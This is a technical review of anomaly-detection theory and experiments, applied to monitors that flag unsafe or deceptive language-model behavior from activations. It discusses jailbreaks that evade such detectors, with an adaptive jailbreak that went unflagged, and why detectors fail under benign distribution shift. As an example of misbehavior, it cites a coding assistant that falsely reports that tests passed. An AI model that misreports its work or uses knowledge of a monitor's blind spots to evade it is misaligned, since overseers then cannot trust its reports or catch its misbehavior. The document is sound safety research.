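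It follows that detection is not learnable over the set of all domains, as long as H contains at least two detectors that differ in what they flag. More surprisingly, Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for the set of all domains in which the benign and anomaly distributions do not overlap. This one has three conditions:

- For every possible input, some detector in H flags it.
- There is no finite limit on how many inputs a detector in H can accept.
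- H has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of points that its detectors can label in every possible way.

Linear rules on activations with 4,096 entries have a VC dimension of 4,097 and meet all three conditions. In ordinary two-class learning, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so choosing a threshold isn't the only problem.

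These are worst-case results over enormous sets of domains, including some in which anomalies occupy tiny gaps between benign examples that no finite sample would reveal. They don't imply that a given detector will do badly on a given kind of misbehavior. A developer can still estimate the FPR from benign data if the sample represents the traffic, but benign data alone doesn't guarantee anything about how many anomalies the detector will miss.

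Learnability can be guaranteed under stronger assumptions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish *uniform* learnability, where one sample size is enough for every domain in the set, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the number of examples can depend on the domain and the method decides when it has seen enough. They prove that non-overlap alone guarantees neither, even with no restriction on H, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

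But if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates benign data from anomalies, detection is non-uniformly learnable. It is uniformly learnable if the benign region also has a limited diameter. Both results also hold without the gap if either the benign data or the anomalies have a sufficiently smooth density. If the benign data form a single convex region, meaning one without holes or dents, and their distribution has a density, detection is non-uniformly learnable. These conditions are not enough for uniform learnability, even if the region also has a limited diameter. Widely separated kinds of benign behavior, like the two clusters above, do not form a convex region.

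Garov and Chaudhuri's general method accepts a point only if it cannot be an anomaly in any domain consistent with the sample. If every anomaly is more than τ away from every benign point, the method accepts everything within τ of a benign example in the sample and flags the rest. It never misses an anomaly, so all its errors are false alarms, and their number depends on how varied benign behavior is.

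Suppose benign behavior comes in 100 equally common kinds, far apart from one another and each compact enough for one example to cover. After 100 examples, the expected FPR is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, the chance that a new case belongs to a kind missing from the sample. After 300 examples it is 5%. With 1,000 kinds, 300 examples leave an expected FPR of 74%, and getting down to 5% takes about 3,000. If the number of kinds has no limit, no fixed sample size guarantees a low expected FPR. Limiting the diameter of the benign region helps because only so many separate kinds can fit inside it.

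In practice, nobody knows τ. A developer who guesses too high will accept misbehavior, and one who guesses too low will need far more data. The theorems also rely on an assumption that favors the detector, which is that it learns from the same benign distribution it will meet later. If a developer trains on Alpaca and deploys on real traffic, more Alpaca examples will not supply the kinds of normal behavior that Alpaca lacks.

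### How the choice of coordinates changes what looks rare

Whether anomalies are "uniform" depends on the coordinates in which a developer measures them. Le Lan and Dinh use this fact to argue that even a perfect density model can't guarantee detection. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the density changes too. In one dimension,

new density at f(x) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Stretching a region lowers its density, even though the same cases still fall there just as often. Suppose the benign density is 1.8 between 0 and 0.5 and 0.2 between 0.5 and 1, so that 90% of cases lie in the left half. Stretching the left half by a factor of 18 lowers its density to 0.1. A density threshold would now flag the left half first, although it still contains 90% of benign cases.

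Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost total for continuous inputs whose density is positive everywhere on a convex domain. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some continuous, invertible change of coordinates makes the density at every point equal to that score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of any two interior points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So training a network to give its benign features a standard bell-curve distribution doesn't ensure that the right cases end up in the tails.

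Rotating all activations or rescaling them by one factor doesn't matter, because it changes the density by the same factor everywhere. Moving to another layer or applying an SAE can matter, and there is rarely a principled reason to think density in one of these representations tracks safety better than in another. The proofs don't carry over directly to discrete data such as text, but Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of tokens can have a similar effect.

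The ratio p(x)/q(x) doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But using it requires an explicit guess at q, the distribution of misbehavior.

Zhang and colleagues dispute part of this argument. If anomalies lie entirely outside the benign region, their true benign density is zero in any coordinates, so a perfect density model would detect them all. The debate began when researchers trained density-estimating image models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models often assigned higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error, since a perfect sample of animal and vehicle photographs would never include a picture of a house number.

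They also show that a model can fit benign data almost perfectly and still rate every anomaly as more likely than a benign outcome. Suppose a benign distribution spreads its probability equally over a million outcomes, and 10,000 other outcomes are anomalies. If a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability onto the anomalies, in equal shares, it rates each of them slightly more likely than a benign outcome. Its average log-likelihood on benign data, the usual measure of fit, falls from −13.8155 by only about 0.01. With 100 anomalies, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the fall is about 0.0001.

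Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise in either set of images would make the two distributions overlap, and that nobody knows whether anomalies in general lie outside the benign region.

In language models, benign behavior and misbehavior seem likely to overlap somewhat, because the same words can be a lie in one conversation and the truth in another, and the activations may differ very little. Where they overlap, no detector can be perfect, and a better model of benign data isn't always a better detector. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the "benign" images came from an image model whose density they could compute exactly, and the anomalies were photographs of celebrities. The exact density gave an AUROC of 0.96, while a partly trained copy of the model gave 0.98.

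Both sides agree that detection needs an assumption about the anomalies. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score, even one computed from the true benign density, there is a different distribution on which the detector does no better than chance, as long as inputs with the same score can differ from one another. For example, moving every point of a circular two-dimensional bell curve centered on the origin onto a diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the origin, produces a very different distribution. But every point keeps the same benign density, so a density threshold flags the same fraction of both distributions.

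### Why atypical does not mean unsafe

A one-class detector flags unusual behavior, but its users want to find unsafe behavior, and rare benign behavior is unusual without being unsafe. Suppose 97% of benign cases follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 3%, perhaps conversations in Welsh, follow a bell curve of the same width a long way off. At an overall FPR of 5%, the level-set rule flags about 2% of the non-Welsh conversations and all of the Welsh ones, because the density among the Welsh conversations never exceeds 0.012 and the threshold is about 0.027. This is the best rule if anomalies are uniformly distributed, because accepting the Welsh conversations would add a lot of volume to the accepted region for few extra benign cases.

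Misbehavior can also look ordinary. When a coding assistant says that all tests passed without having run them, it writes a sentence that honest assistants write all the time. Suppose this report has a density of 0.1 among benign cases and 0.2 among misbehaving ones, while a harmless request in Welsh has densities of 0.001 and 0.00001. A one-class detector uses only the benign density, which is a hundred times lower for the Welsh request, so it ranks that request as more suspicious. Comparing the two densities reverses the ranking, because the report's density is twice as high among misbehaving cases as among benign ones, while the Welsh request's is a hundred times lower.

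Collecting more varied benign data from real traffic makes the Welsh request look less strange, but it can make the false report look even more normal. If nobody has checked the traffic, it probably contains some false reports, and the detector will learn them as part of normal behavior.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), makes a related objection to detectors that reuse the features of an image classifier. Such a detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, not whether the input comes from a different source. In one test, they trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier could separate its three training classes without learning features that distinguish dogs from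 cats.

Even when useful features exist, benign data doesn't show which ones they are. Li and colleagues took four image models trained on a much larger and more varied set of photographs and computed the Mahalanobis distance along a limited number of directions, which they chose using the anomalies themselves. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one of these models, directions chosen for one set of anomalies made the detector worse at finding other anomalies.

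Language models are probably less prone to the dogs-and-cats failure, since predicting varied text benefits from a much wider range of features than sorting pictures into three classes. The problem of choosing among features seems harder to avoid, because topic, language and format all affect activations, and a purely benign sample gives no evidence that they matter less than signs of deception.

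Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may still work in practice because real datasets have favorable properties, such as a gap between benign data and anomalies. Li and colleagues' objection seems stronger for misbehavior, because a gap is much less plausible between a true test report and a false one than between photographs and house numbers.

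### What changes with some labeled misbehavior

Fang and colleagues exclude methods trained on examples of anomalies, which they note perform much better. Their impossibility theorems therefore do not apply to a two-class probe, which is trained on both benign and misbehaving examples. If those examples come from the same distributions as the cases the probe is later used on, ordinary learning theory applies, and a finite VC dimension is enough for the probe to approach the best detector of its form.

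The best detector of that form may still be poor. In the two-cluster example, a linear rule can split the line at only one point. To catch misbehavior around 0, it must also flag one of the benign clusters, which gives an FPR of about 50% no matter how many labeled examples it has. A linear probe with thousands of input dimensions can often find another direction that separates misbehavior from benign behavior, but it fails when misbehavior lies between benign kinds in every available direction.

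Labels also cover only the misbehavior that someone has collected. A rule based on p(x)/q(x) is optimal for the misbehavior distribution q used to build it, but it can be useless for a different one. The rule is also no longer guaranteed to be optimal if the benign data changes. Theories of domain generalization, which deal with classifiers that must work on data from new sources, need further assumptions to provide a replacement guarantee.

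Li and colleagues argue that training on sample anomalies doesn't solve the problem they describe, which is to detect any input from a different source than the normal data. A lie detector has the narrower task of separating lies from honest answers, so it doesn't need to detect that a conversation is in Welsh. No theorem settles whether training on labeled lies in English is enough to separate lies from honest answers in Welsh.

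## Image experiments that add kinds of normal data

Image experiments can vary the breadth of normal data directly, because standard image datasets are sorted into classes. Researchers treat some classes as normal, train a detector on those, and use other classes as anomalies. They often use MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

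Lee and Lee (2020), in *Sub-clusters of Normal Data for Anomaly Detection*, kept the same five anomaly classes throughout and raised the number of normal classes from one to five. They compared two self-supervised detectors, which learn from a task that needs no labels. One of them, RotNet, learns to predict how far a normal image has been turned. Its predictions should be confident for familiar kinds of image and uncertain for others, so uncertainty counts as a sign of an anomaly. The other, SSL, works on a similar principle. Lee and Lee's own detector is a classifier that learns to tell the normal classes apart, and it flags an image if no class gets a high probability. The AUROCs were:

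| Normal classes | SSL, digits | RotNet, digits | Classifier, digits | SSL, photos | RotNet, photos | Classifier, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | 0.73 | 0.62 | – |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The classifier needs at least two classes, so it has no result for one class. When five classes of photographs count as normal, SSL ranks images barely better than chance, while the classifier does about as well as it did with two.

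The comparison favors the classifier because it receives class labels and the other two do not. The order of the classes also matters, because the normal photographs start with airplanes and cars and end with cats and deer, while the anomalies include dogs and horses. The later steps therefore make the normal data more similar to the anomalies as well as broader. But the classifier's performance did not decline, even with the same cats in the normal data and dogs among the anomalies.

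In a cleaner test, Lee and Lee kept the normal photographs fixed and changed only how many groups the classifier learned to separate them into. With ten kinds of car from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the AUROC against other vehicles rose from 0.58 with two groups to 0.71 with all ten kinds separate. With 44 kinds of mammal, going from 4 groups to 44 raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.81. Since the photographs were the same within each comparison, the gain came from modeling the kinds separately.

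Much of that gain may depend on having good labels. When Lee and Lee used visual similarity instead of labels and scored images by their distance from the nearest normal ones, the average AUROC over six datasets was 0.66, against 0.62 for SSL. The classifier trained with labels beat SSL on anomalies close to the normal data, such as other breeds of dog (0.72 to 0.62), but lost on remote ones such as spider webs and cauliflowers (0.76 to 0.87). Like the dog classifier that accepts a raccoon, it has to assign every image to one of the classes it knows.

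### Broader data or closer anomalies

A harder version of the test makes every class normal except one. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, ran it on a method with no training stage of its own. The method takes features from a network already trained on ImageNet and scores each new image by its distance from the closest normal images. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.925 with one normal class and 0.717 with nine. For a self-supervised method that predicts how an image has been transformed, the average fell from 0.860 to 0.617.

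Bergman and colleagues suggest that varied training data causes the self-supervised method to fail. The method works only if the network fails on unfamiliar images, and a network trained on nine kinds of object can often predict the orientation of a tenth. This can't explain why the nearest-neighbor method also got worse, since it does no training on the normal images. The more likely reason is that the anomalies changed. Most anomalies look nothing like an airplane when airplanes are the only normal class, but when every class except cats is normal, every anomaly is a cat and the normal set contains 5,000 dogs. Storing each kind of normal image separately doesn't help detect an anomaly that closely resembles one of those kinds.

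In the same experiments, treating normal data as a single region barely hurt detection when that data was narrow. On CIFAR-10, replacing the stored normal images with one central point lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.919.

Singh, Luo and Li (2021) found in *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection* that when normal data spans several classes, training a single detector on all of them usually works better than training one per class and flagging only what every detector rejects. Each extra detector is another chance to accept an anomaly. If nine detectors each wrongly accept 5% of anomalies, independently of one another, together they accept 37%. Across pairs of normal CIFAR-10 classes, the DROCC method had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.73 with a single detector and 0.42 to 0.69 with separate detectors. These ranges exclude an outlier at 0.84 for the single detector and a similar one for the separate detectors.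 There were exceptions to the overall finding, and the paper's proof that a single detector is better assumes that its output is the average of the separate detectors' outputs, which need not be true.

Pooled detectors still got worse as Singh and colleagues added normal classes. On pictures of clothing, Deep SVDD, which learns features that pack all normal images around one center, had a mean AUROC of 0.85 with two normal classes, 0.73 with five and 0.65 with nine. The group's own method, DeepMAD, gives each class its own center and trains each model to push the other normal classes away. It scored 0.83, 0.77 and 0.76 with the same numbers of classes. Separate models seem to help much more when each learns how its kind of normal data differs from the others than when each learns one kind in isolation.

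### How reconstruction models learn to copy

Factory inspection is a different test because the anomaly is a defect in a familiar object rather than an unfamiliar object. Many inspection systems use *reconstruction*, in which a network learns to reproduce images of good parts, or features of those images. A large error in reproducing a new part suggests a defect. This method works only if the network reproduces defects poorly.

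*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) describes how a network trained to reconstruct normal images can fail to reveal defects because it reconstructs them too well. The simplest way to reproduce every training image is to copy the input, which the paper calls the "identical shortcut", and a network that does this will reproduce scratches as well.

A one-number example shows why more varied normal data makes a network more likely to copy its input. Suppose the network computes y = wx + b and the anomaly score is the distance between y and x. If every normal part has x = 3, the network can learn w = 0 and b = 3 and output 3 for every input. A defective part with x = 5 then has an error of 2. If normal parts come in two kinds, with x = 3 and x = 7, the only values that reproduce both are w = 1 and b = 0, which copy any input. The defective part now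 has an error of 0. A more flexible network can fit both kinds in other ways, but copying is often the easiest to learn.

You et al. used MVTec-AD, a collection of images of 15 categories of manufactured objects and materials such as bottles, screws and leather. They trained detectors on either one category at a time or all 15 together, and tested them on the same defects. Six earlier methods all did worse when trained on all 15, with AUROC falling by between 0.06 and 0.19. The largest fall was from 0.961 to 0.775. A simple reconstruction network trained on all 15 categories reproduced normal images more accurately than networks trained on single categories, but was much worse at finding defects.

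The paper's own model, UniAD, hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.966 when trained on each category separately and 0.965 when trained on all of them together. It rebuilds each part of an image as a weighted mix of the image's features, and vectors learned from normal images help choose the weights. Because those vectors suit normal features, the model should reproduce defects poorly. UniAD also hides each patch and its neighbors from the step that rebuilds it, and trains on noisy inputs. A comparable network without the learned vectors had an AUROC of 0.695. Adding one set of vectors raised it to 0.876, and the full design reached 0.965. UniAD never receives category labels, so a detector can handle diverse normal data without being told which kinds it contains.

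Lin, Chen and Chen (2024) use class labels in *Feature Purified Transformer With Cross-level Feature Guiding Decoder*. They attribute the failure on diverse normal data to the same widening that makes a single bell curve fit two clusters badly. Their model learns a prototype, or typical pattern, for each class, guesses which class an image belongs to, and filters out features that do not match that class's prototype. With five normal classes, removing the filter and the decoder designed to work with it lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.73 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.90 to 0.75 on MNIST. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports that a class-aware model did better when trained on pooled data than when trained category by category, while SimpleNet, a leading single-category method, did poorly on pooled data.

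In most of these factory experiments, researchers trained one model on all categories but computed its AUROC within each category, so differences in baseline score between, say, screws and bottles did not affect the results. Those differences matter when a single threshold must cover every category. *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024) mixed all the categories at test time and found that earlier models performed noticeably worse.

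### Results with up to 160 categories

By 2026, the best pooled detectors had almost solved the 15-category test, and researchers had moved on to larger collections. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Prototype-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Scalable Multi-Class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, used one with 160 categories of industrial object and trained each detector on 30, 60, 100 or all 160 of them. Their own detector is called DPDiff-AD. The AUROCs for whole images were:

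| Categories | SimpleNet | UniAD | MambaAD | Dinomaly | DPDiff-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.754 | 0.785 | 0.874 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| 60 | 0.679 | 0.716 | 0.762 | 0.897 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.702 | 0.725 | 0.879 | 0.924 |
| 160 | 0.537 | 0.675 | 0.817 | 0.854 | 0.924 |

UniAD, which lost nothing at 15 categories, loses 0.11 between 30 and 160, so its protection against copying delayed the problem but did not remove it. Dinomaly, which uses features from a much stronger pretrained network, loses 0.06. Better features seem to reduce the effect of breadth but not eliminate it.

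Part of the decline may be unrelated to breadth, because the objects and defects tested differ from row to row. MambaAD's recovery at 160 categories is hard to explain by breadth alone. But DPDiff-AD was tested on the same objects and lost only 0.01, so the larger sets can't simply have been too hard.

DPDiff-AD also reconstructs features, but it guides the reconstruction with eight "local" prototypes for details and two "global" ones for the overall distribution. It can use far fewer prototypes than categories because it computes new ones from each image's features. With 30 categories, an improved version of Dinomaly located defective pixels better than DPDiff-AD did, but that advantage had disappeared by 160 categories.

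Results on scans of three-dimensional objects are similar. *Towards Generalizable 3D Anomaly Detection via Relational Inconsistency Modeling* (2026) found that pooling object categories for training did not automatically improve the detectors it compared, even though pooling gave them more examples to learn from.

### Adding examples of what is not normal

Another way to stop a detector from accepting too much is *outlier exposure*, which means training it on unrelated, non-normal examples alongside the normal data. These examples need not resemble the anomalies the detector later has to detect. In tests by You and colleagues with five normal CIFAR-10 classes, a detector called FCDD had a mean AUROC of 0.558. Adding 10,000 photographs from a related collection raised it to 0.789, though UniAD reached 0.872 without them.

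In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) studied how many outliers a detector needs and how varied they must be. They used one normal class at a time, so their results are about the diversity of the outliers, not of the normal data. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary two-class classifier trained to separate the normal class from random photographs had a mean AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.901 for the best detector trained without outliers. On ImageNet, 64 random photographs were enough for the classifier to beat the previous best method.

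More varied outliers improved detection, but a single outlier class was already surprisingly useful. A classifier trained to distinguish automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting non-automobiles, even though the test contained no beavers. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few examples can't represent everything abnormal.

Ruff and colleagues attribute this to the structure of photographs, which contain information at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. One picture of a beaver therefore supplies many features that automobiles lack. Detection quickly got worse as they blurred the ImageNet outliers, which removed fine detail. On MNIST digits, which have little multiscale structure, a detector with a closed boundary around the normal class beat the ordinary classifier however many outlier classes they used.

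### Widening normal only at test time

All these experiments refit the detector on broader data. Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?*, instead kept the detector fixed and broadened the definition of "normal". They trained on the strictest normal class, such as healthy skin with no marks, then also counted mild abnormalities, such as benign moles, as normal at test time.

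Most detectors separated normal from abnormal less well when mild abnormalities were counted as normal, because they had given mild and serious abnormalities similarly high scores. Retinal photographs were an exception. The detectors could hardly tell mild disease from health in these images, so counting the mild cases as normal made the task easier.

On factory parts, the scores of every conventional detector that Cao and colleagues compared tracked the area of a defect more closely than the harm it would do, so a large smudge could outrank a small cut in a wire. A detector built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, held up better on several datasets when the normal data became more varied. It was given only three normal examples, but its prompt described the application, which provided some information about which differences mattered.

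### From images to language models

The copying failure should carry over to language models, because it depends on how a reconstruction network learns, not on what its inputs represent. A network trained to reproduce benign activations could learn to reproduce deceptive ones too, and more varied benign data would make that more likely. The weakness of single-region detectors should carry over for the same reason. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this weakness by using clusters of safe activations.

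Kinds of benign text may be harder to keep apart than objects such as bottles and screws, because a single conversation can mix code, fiction and a complaint about an invoice. Misbehavior is probably more like a factory defect than an unfamiliar object, since a lie usually appears in an otherwise ordinary conversation. But a lie may be harder to detect than a scratch, because it may not leave a visible mark. Of the image results, the success of outlier exposure is the least safe to assume for text. If it depends on the many scales of detail in photographs, training on one collection of lies may help a detector recognize other lies much less than training on images of beavers helps it recognize trucks.

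Most of these experiments also test one-class detectors, so we can learn little from them about linear probes trained on both honest and deceptive answers. Like most tests of language-model detectors, they use a far higher share of anomalies than real traffic contains. In Feng and colleagues' largest test, SimpleNet ranked images almost at random but had an average precision of 88.5%. The average precision of a random ranking is close to the share of anomalies, which suggests that nearly nine in ten test images were defective.

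## Detectors fitted only to safe language-model activations

In the image experiments, the detectors that worked best on varied normal data usually modeled each kind of data separately. Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to language models with a sparse-feature detector, which they tested on benign data from sources not used to train it.

### How the detector works

1. The language model answers each safe prompt, and Chen and colleagues record the activation at the last token of the answer, at one layer in the middle or later part of the network.
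2. They train an SAE with 16,384 features on these activations.
3. They sort the safe examples into clusters with k-means. This procedure assigns each example to the nearest of several centers, moves each center to the mean of its examples, and repeats.
4. They count how often each feature is active across all safe examples and keep only the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. This selection, the *mask*, is the same for every cluster.
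5. For a new input with features z, they find the nearest center μ and add up the differences on the features in the mask: s(x) = Σ|zⱼ − μⱼ|.

Suppose the mask keeps three features, the nearest center has the values 2, 0.5 and 1, and a new input has 2.5, 0.5 and 4. The score is 0.5 + 0 + 3 = 3.5. A feature outside the mask adds nothing to this distance, even if it is strongly active during an attack and almost never active in safe data. The detector therefore relies on unusual strengths in common features. Within a typical cluster, safe and unsafe examples share at least 94% of the mask features that are usually active in either group.

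A second version learns a separate mask for each cluster and, for most models, small adjustments to the SAE. It scores an input by how badly the adjusted SAE reconstructs the input's activation.

### Results on familiar kinds of safe data

Chen and colleagues tested six open models. They fitted the detectors to 80% of about 206,000 safe examples per model and used the rest as benign test cases. The unsafe cases came from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (jailbreaks from eight attack methods). The AUROCs, averaged over the three kinds of unsafe data, were:

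| Detector | Qwen2-1.5B | Ministral-8B | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-oss-20B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, shared mask | 0.762 | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| Clusters, learned masks | 0.794 | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.901 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.780 | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
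| Deep SVDD | 0.507 | 0.389 | 0.475 | 0.389 | 0.535 | 0.665 |
| Supervised linear probe | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.983 |

The supervised probe, which learned from both safe and unsafe examples, performed best on every model. Its lead was larger at a fixed false positive rate. At 5%, the shared-mask detector caught 26% to 68% of unsafe cases, depending on the model, and the probe caught 88% to 96%.

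Mahalanobis distance treats all safe data as one region, yet its average AUROC over the five larger models was 0.893, compared with 0.904 for the shared-mask detector. A single region can apparently work even when the safe data are varied. This may be because the safe examples differ mostly in topic and format, and Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those differences.

Chen and colleagues argue that detection works because nearby safe examples share a small set of active features, but their results only partly support this. Learning a mask for each cluster gave an average of 0.909, while choosing the most frequent features within each cluster gave 0.790, well below the shared mask.

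Two features of the test also favor the detectors. The safe pool includes the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen and the models' own refusals of HarmBench attacks, so the benign test cases come from the same sources as the training data. The detectors learn from safe data alone, but Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the mask size by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. On Ministral-8B, for example, the shared-mask detector's AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100.

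With a single threshold, the false positive rate varied widely between clusters, even on familiar data. On LLaMA3-8B, 98 clusters contained at least ten safe test examples. When the overall false positive rate was 5%, the detector flagged none of the safe examples in 71 of these clusters and more than half in seven others.

### Two unfamiliar kinds of benign data

To make the test harder, Chen and colleagues added two benign datasets that the detectors had not been fitted to. HellaSwag contains 10,042 short descriptions of everyday situations, and a model has to pick a sensible ending for each. HH-RLHF-helpful contributed 43,835 conversations in which people ask an assistant for help. Together, the two datasets made up more than half of the benign test cases.

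They tested the shared-mask detector as it was, then again after calibrating it with a small labeled sample. They set the threshold for a 5% FPR on familiar safe data both times:

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | New benign flagged before | New benign flagged after | Unsafe caught before | Unsafe caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
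| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 84.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% | 29.5% | 77.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 68.1% |

Before calibration, the detector for Qwen2-1.5B flagged 92% of the new benign examples and almost none of the unsafe ones. On three of the six models, the detector ranked examples worse than chance. Neither new source is unusual, and requests for help are among the most ordinary kinds of chatbot traffic. These results are strong evidence that a fixed one-class detector can fail badly when benign traffic changes.

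The detection rates before calibration in the table are much lower than the 26% to 68% in the first test. The new benign data can't explain this difference, because adding benign cases doesn't change how many unsafe cases score above a threshold set on familiar data. The likely reason is that the first test gives the three kinds of unsafe data equal weight, while the second pools all unsafe examples, so the largest collections have the most effect on the rate.

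Chen and colleagues point out that the AUROCs in the two tests aren't comparable either, because the benign cases differ. For Qwen2-1.5B, the AUROC of 0.986 with calibration should be compared with 0.265, not 0.762.

### What the calibration learns

The calibration sample contains 1% of the unsafe examples, 1% of the new benign ones and half of the familiar safe ones. That comes to roughly 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 new benign ones per model. For each cluster c, Chen and colleagues replace the score s with

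g = a_c·s + b_c,

and choose a_c and b_c by logistic regression on the labeled examples in that cluster. Where a cluster has few labels, a penalty keeps its two numbers close to those from a fit to all clusters together. The slope a_c can be negative, which reverses the ranking in clusters where unsafe examples lie closer to the center than safe ones.

This works so well because the new benign examples and the unsafe ones fall into different clusters. On every model, half of the new benign examples fell into one to three clusters, and half of the unsafe ones fell into two to nine other clusters. On LLaMA3-8B, a single cluster contained 60,372 unsafe examples and 510 safe ones. Calibration can therefore raise the scores in clusters full of unsafe examples and lower them in clusters full of HellaSwag questions.

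The cluster an activation falls in may separate safe from unsafe cases better than its distance from the cluster's center. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, the best rule that uses only the cluster has an error rate of (1 − d)/2, where d is the share of unsafe examples that would have to change clusters to match the distribution of the safe ones. On Qwen2-1.5B, d was 0.72 when measured against the safe training data, which suggests an error rate of about 14%. A rule with that error rate on both groups would have an AUROC of at least 0.86, while distance from the center had an AUROC of 0.762 in the first test.

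After calibration, the detector is no longer one-class, because it uses labeled misbehavior to decide which kinds of unfamiliar input to flag. It can still be built with few labels, since the AUROC was already between 0.730 and 0.892 with only about ten labeled unsafe examples. But the method's original attraction was that it could catch kinds of misbehavior nobody had labeled, and the test doesn't show whether it still can after calibration.

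It also does not show what happens with a third kind of benign data, because the calibration and test sets contained different examples from the same two benign sources. Legal contracts, for example, might fall into a cluster that calibration had marked as safe or into one that it had marked as unsafe. A fairer test of generalization would calibrate on HellaSwag and test on the requests for help, or the reverse.

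The supervised probe had AUROCs of 0.953 to 0.981 in the same comparison, slightly below the calibrated shared-mask detector on four of the six models and slightly above it on the other two. The table's caption implies that Chen and colleagues calibrated the probe too, but they don't explain how they did so for a detector that has no clusters. They also give no result for the probe before calibration, so the experiment doesn't show whether new benign data degrades a two-class probe less than a one-class detector.

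Calibration also improved other one-class methods. The Gaussian mixture reached 0.901 to 0.985. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the labels, not the sparse features.

Deliberate attacks are a separate weakness. Chen and colleagues ran an adaptive jailbreak, which adjusts its prompt until the model stops refusing, on 50 harmful requests. It succeeded on 49 with LLaMA3-8B and 47 with Qwen2-1.5B. The shared-mask detector flagged none of them, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

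### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many safe examples their detector needs. It compares the detector fitted to n examples with an ideal version, which has the centers, mask and threshold that unlimited safe data would produce. For a new input from the same safe distribution, with high probability over the training sample,

P(the two detectors disagree) ≤ η + L·ε.

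Here η is the share of safe inputs that the two versions assign to different clusters, ε bounds the difference between the versions' scores on the other inputs, and L measures how densely safe scores are packed around the threshold. The part of ε that comes from estimating the centers shrinks in proportion to √(m/n), where m is the largest number of mask features that vary within any cluster. The theorem helps explain why working in 16,384 dimensions need not require a very large number of examples.

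The total number of features, d, matters only for finding the mask, which requires

n ≥ 8·ln(4d/δ)/γ².

In this condition, δ is the allowed chance of failure and γ is the difference in frequency between the last feature in the mask and the first one left out. Doubling the number of features barely changes the number of training examples required, but halving γ quadruples it. With 165,000 training examples and δ = 5%, γ has to be at least 2.6 percentage points. The masks for LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B contain 400 features. When these are ranked by frequency, the average gap between one feature and the next is at most 0.25 points, so the condition probably doesn't hold for these masks. That may not matter much, because swapping two features that are almost equally common should hardly change the detector.

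The theorem's bound includes the clustering errors, but the theorem doesn't show that they become small. It also assumes an SAE trained on separate data, whereas Chen and colleagues trained theirs on the same safe pool. More importantly, it doesn't cover benign data from a new source or establish how much misbehavior even the ideal detector would catch. It guarantees that the detector learns the safe distribution its training data come from, and the HellaSwag test violates the assumption that benign test data come from that same distribution.

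### Mechanistic anomaly detection on "quirky" models

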